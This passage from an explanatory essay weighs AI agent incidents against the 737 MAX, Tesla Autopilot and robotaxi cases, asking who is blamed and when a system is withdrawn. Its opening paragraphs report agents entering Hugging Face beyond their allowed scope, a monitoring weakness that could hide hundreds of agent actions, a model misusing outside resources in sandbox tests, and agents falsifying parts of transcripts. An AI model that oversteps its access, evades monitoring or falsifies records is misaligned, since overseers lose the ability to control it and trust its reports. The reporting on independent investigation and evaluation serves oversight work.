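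OpenAI's later evidence is better but still incomplete. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitoring with knowledge of that incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of failure. Having agents attack the new environment is a stronger test, because it can reveal unknown weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several more weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

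Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had not predicted misconduct this serious, and it has added tests that include a misconfigured task with no permitted solution. On 24 November it published a related evaluation, Siren, which gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, a model involved in the earlier incidents, misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models.

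That is a large improvement on a relevant test. Still, Anthropic designed the scenarios and ran them on its own models, and the rates do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use. Even 0.6% would matter in an evaluation that a company runs thousands of times, so a sealed environment is still needed.

Investigators also need records they can trust. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days in total, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with enough access to run the models themselves. Anthropic has since moved towards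 this. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions.

### Who takes the blame

In her 2019 paper on the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Elish criticized public accounts for focusing more on their mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

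The idea fits part of the 737 MAX story. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing stressed that an existing emergency procedure would have stopped MCAS, though pilots had not known MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew began that procedure but could not move the stabiliser by hand at their speed. American investigators later argued that the official Ethiopian report did not adequately cover the crew's errors, such as leaving the engines at high thrust. Both views can be right, because a pilot can make mistakes during an emergency that the manufacturer should have prevented.

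A Florida court case tests the idea. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached for it while pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of his speed. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

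McGee settled with the victims. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and allowed drivers to use it on roads it was not designed for. They also accused the company of hiding or losing data from the crash, which Tesla called an honest mistake.

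The verdict only partly supports Elish. The jury put most of the fault on McGee, the nearest human, but he had far more control than the people Elish describes, since he could have watched the road and kept his foot off the accelerator. The jury also held Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. A better example of a moral crumple zone is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but they did not charge Uber.

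In February 2026 the judge in the Tesla case refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the division of fault may not be final. Other juries could decide differently, especially where the driver was not pressing the accelerator.

In the AI incidents, nobody had approved the agents' actions one by one, so no operator was in a position like the driver's. The blame could still fall on a junior engineer who misses an alert at night. OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly protects that engineer by letting her pause the work without first proving that something is wrong. An automatic pause would protect her better, and OpenAI says it eventually aims to have one for severe cases.

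### When withdrawal does more harm

Withdrawing a system can be a mistake even after a serious failure, if whatever replaces it is worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,600 more people died on the roads in the following year as a result. Grounding the 737 MAX did not carry the same risk, because most passengers could fly on other airliners with much better records.

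Robotaxis are a harder case because suspending them could also cause injuries. At the crash rates Waymo has published, replacing a million miles of its driving with human driving would lead to about three more injury crashes. A month's suspension of a fleet that drives 10 million miles a month could therefore cause about 31. The suspension would be worthwhile if a newly discovered fault threatened to cause more harm than that, but not as a punishment for one crash of a kind that human drivers cause every day. The argument against suspension is weaker for Cruise, which had less evidence that it was safer than human drivers and had given its regulators reason to doubt that evidence.

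The wholesaler can make the same comparison. Suppose its program gets 1% of orders wrong and the buyer, ordering by hand, gets 2% wrong. After an error that costs $50,000, the company considers suspending the program for 20 working days. At 300 orders a day, the buyer would make about 60 more mistakes than the program. If each mistake costs $100, the suspension costs $6,000, so it makes sense only if the chance of preventing another $50,000 loss is more than 12%.

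A narrower withdrawal may avoid this choice. If the error came from a new supplier's catalogue, the company can stop the program from ordering from that supplier and let it keep placing other orders. The DMV let Cruise keep testing with drivers, and OpenAI prioritized restarting safety research. But the company has to find the fault before it can isolate it. Until then, stopping the whole program for a day adds only about three mistakes for the wholesaler.
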